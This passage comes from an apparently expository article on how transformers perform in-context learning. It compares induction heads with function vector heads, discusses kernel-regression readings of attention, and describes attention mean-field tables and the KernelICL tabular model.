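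Yin and Steinhardt therefore disabled induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over the whole set of tasks. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap grew with model size. The conclusion was the same when they replaced the outputs with zeros, as *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) did.

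On the older measure, which compares the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more, although their lead shrank as models grew. This reversed the pattern in all but the smaller models, which suggests that much of the earlier disagreement was about what to measure.

The method gives function vector heads an advantage. Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to example-based tasks, but selected induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. We should therefore expect function vector heads to matter more for example-based tasks. The researchers used different tasks for selection and testing, which avoids the worst form of circularity, but both sets of tasks were example-based, so the advantage remains.

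The training history suggests a link between the two mechanisms. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no induction heads had started as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that learning to copy helps models learn the more abstract mechanism.

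### Can a task description be a kernel sum?

Function vectors are hard to reconcile with the view that the model takes a vote among the labels in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt gave models prompts with shuffled labels and added the task's function vector. In most models, this recovered most of the accuracy they had with intact prompts, even though the labels in the prompt were wrong. The vector is an average over other prompts with other queries, so it contains no comparison between the current query and the current examples.

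The answer may also be absent from the prompt. If the task is to give a word's opposite and the query is "hot", "cold" need not be among the ten example labels, and if it is absent, a vote among those labels cannot choose it. In the categorical model of Wang and colleagues, a sum of label embeddings can favour a class that none of the examples has, if the embedding of that class lies between those of the example labels. But that would not explain why the answer is the opposite of "hot" in particular.

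A kernel method can also produce a description of the task, however. If the kernel has a finite feature map φ, the vector Σ_i y_i φ(x_i) summarizes the examples for every possible query, which is also why linear attention takes little compute. For linear regression, this vector is the one-step estimate of the slopes, and it describes the task completely. A function vector could in principle be a sum of this kind.

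In a kernel method, the rest of the computation is one inner product, whereas in a language model, dozens of layers process the query together with the task vector and can draw on everything the model has learned about words. The "feature learner" of Gu and colleagues works similarly on a smaller scale. Its attention layer finds a direction, and a stored curve turns the result into a prediction. The prompt supplies only enough information to choose among computations already stored in the weights.

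Yin and Steinhardt's result is therefore strong evidence that few-shot accuracy depends on more than copying or averaging labels. It does not show how the function vector heads compute their output from the examples. Yin and Steinhardt also did not test whether the heads that Han and colleagues found in GPT-J belong to either group.

### When the similarity depends on the prompt

In a single softmax layer with a fixed kernel, the ratio of the weights on two examples is

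k(x, x_i) / k(x, x_j)

because the divisor cancels. Adding, removing or relabelling a third example cannot change this ratio. In the first layer of a language model, where a token's hidden state depends only on the token and its position, that holds for individual tokens.

The kernel description of in-context prediction stops holding in later layers, which compare hidden states that already mix information from earlier tokens. Changing the label of the first example can then change the similarity computed between the query and the fourth example.

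Experiments are needed to tell how much this matters in practice, because a head could still respond mainly to the part of the state that comes from one example. The key vectors in GPT-J are some evidence for this, since they encode what the model would predict from the example's text alone.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how far a fixed table of similarities can replace attention. For each head, they averaged the attention that a token such as "October" gives to a token such as "cold" over a large body of text. The result is a kernel in a loose sense. It has one number for each pair of vocabulary entries, need not be symmetric, and does not change with the context.

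Early in the training of Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters, replacing every attention head with its averaged kernel did not worsen the prediction of real text. The replacement began to worsen prediction around the time induction heads appear, and the harm grew as training continued. The ability to use the context thus develops together with the part of attention that a fixed table cannot reproduce.

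The table still predicts averages well in fully trained models. Adler and colleagues started from the input embeddings and applied the averaged attention layer by layer. Without fitting any parameters, they could track the mean hidden state of each vocabulary entry in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. A table built from how often words occur together predicted less accurately.

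The deviations from the table are more relevant to in-context learning. They were larger on prompts that required more use of the context, and the heads with the largest average deviations included known in-context learning heads. The deviations also worked as function vectors. When Adler and colleagues chose the heads with the largest deviations and added those deviations to the model's hidden states, the model performed the task about as well as it did with heads chosen by Todd and colleagues' slower method.

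This failure is unsurprising because a table of token pairs is a very restricted kernel. It can distinguish two film reviews only by the words they contain, and it cannot represent an induction head, whose attention depends on what came before each token. A fixed kernel that compared whole examples, like the prediction similarity of Han and colleagues, could still succeed. The experiment does show that we would have to use such a kernel to explain the attention weights that depend on the surrounding text.

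All of these language models have at most 14 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or earlier. Function vector heads became more important with size even within this range, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

### Tables of data, with the kernel built in

For data in tables, researchers can require a model to use kernel regression. Tabular foundation models are transformers that take a whole labeled training table as context and predict the labels of new rows without changing their weights. TabPFN, an early example, learned to do this from millions of artificial datasets, so its training is much more like that of the small transformers in the theory than that of a language model.

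Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, modified a model of this kind called TabICL. Normally, TabICL turns each new row into a vector of 512 numbers, and a small neural network converts that vector into a prediction. Their version, KernelICL, replaces this last network with a weighted average of the training labels:

Σ_i K(h(x), h(x_i)) y_i / Σ_j K(h(x), h(x_j))

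Here h(x) is a projection of the 512 numbers, and K is a Gaussian kernel, an exponential dot product or a nearest-neighbour rule.

The Gaussian and nearest-neighbour versions use distances, which make sense only if training rows and new rows pass through the same map h. In an ordinary model they do not, because a training row enters with its label and a new row enters without one. KernelICL therefore passes every training row through the last stage a second time, as if it were a new row, so two rows with identical entries get identical vectors.

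On 55 datasets from the TALENT benchmark, KernelICL performed about as well as existing tabular foundation models. A user can also see which training rows determined a prediction, and how many. Miftachov and colleagues measure this number by the perplexity of the weights, the exponential of their entropy. Sixteen equal weights have a perplexity of 16. The weights 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, from dot-product softmax in the small example, have a perplexity of 2.3.

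So averaging labels at the last step need not reduce accuracy. But the map h depends on the whole training table, including its labels, and h is so flexible that the kernel form rules out very little. When a training row passes through the last stage as a new row, it can attend to its own labelled copy, so its vector may already contain its label. The vector for a new row may likewise already contain a prediction. The final average would then give most of its weight to training rows whose labels match that prediction, much as the heads in GPT-J give more weight to examples with the right sentiment. The weights show a user which rows the model treats as similar, but not how the transformer arrived at that similarity.
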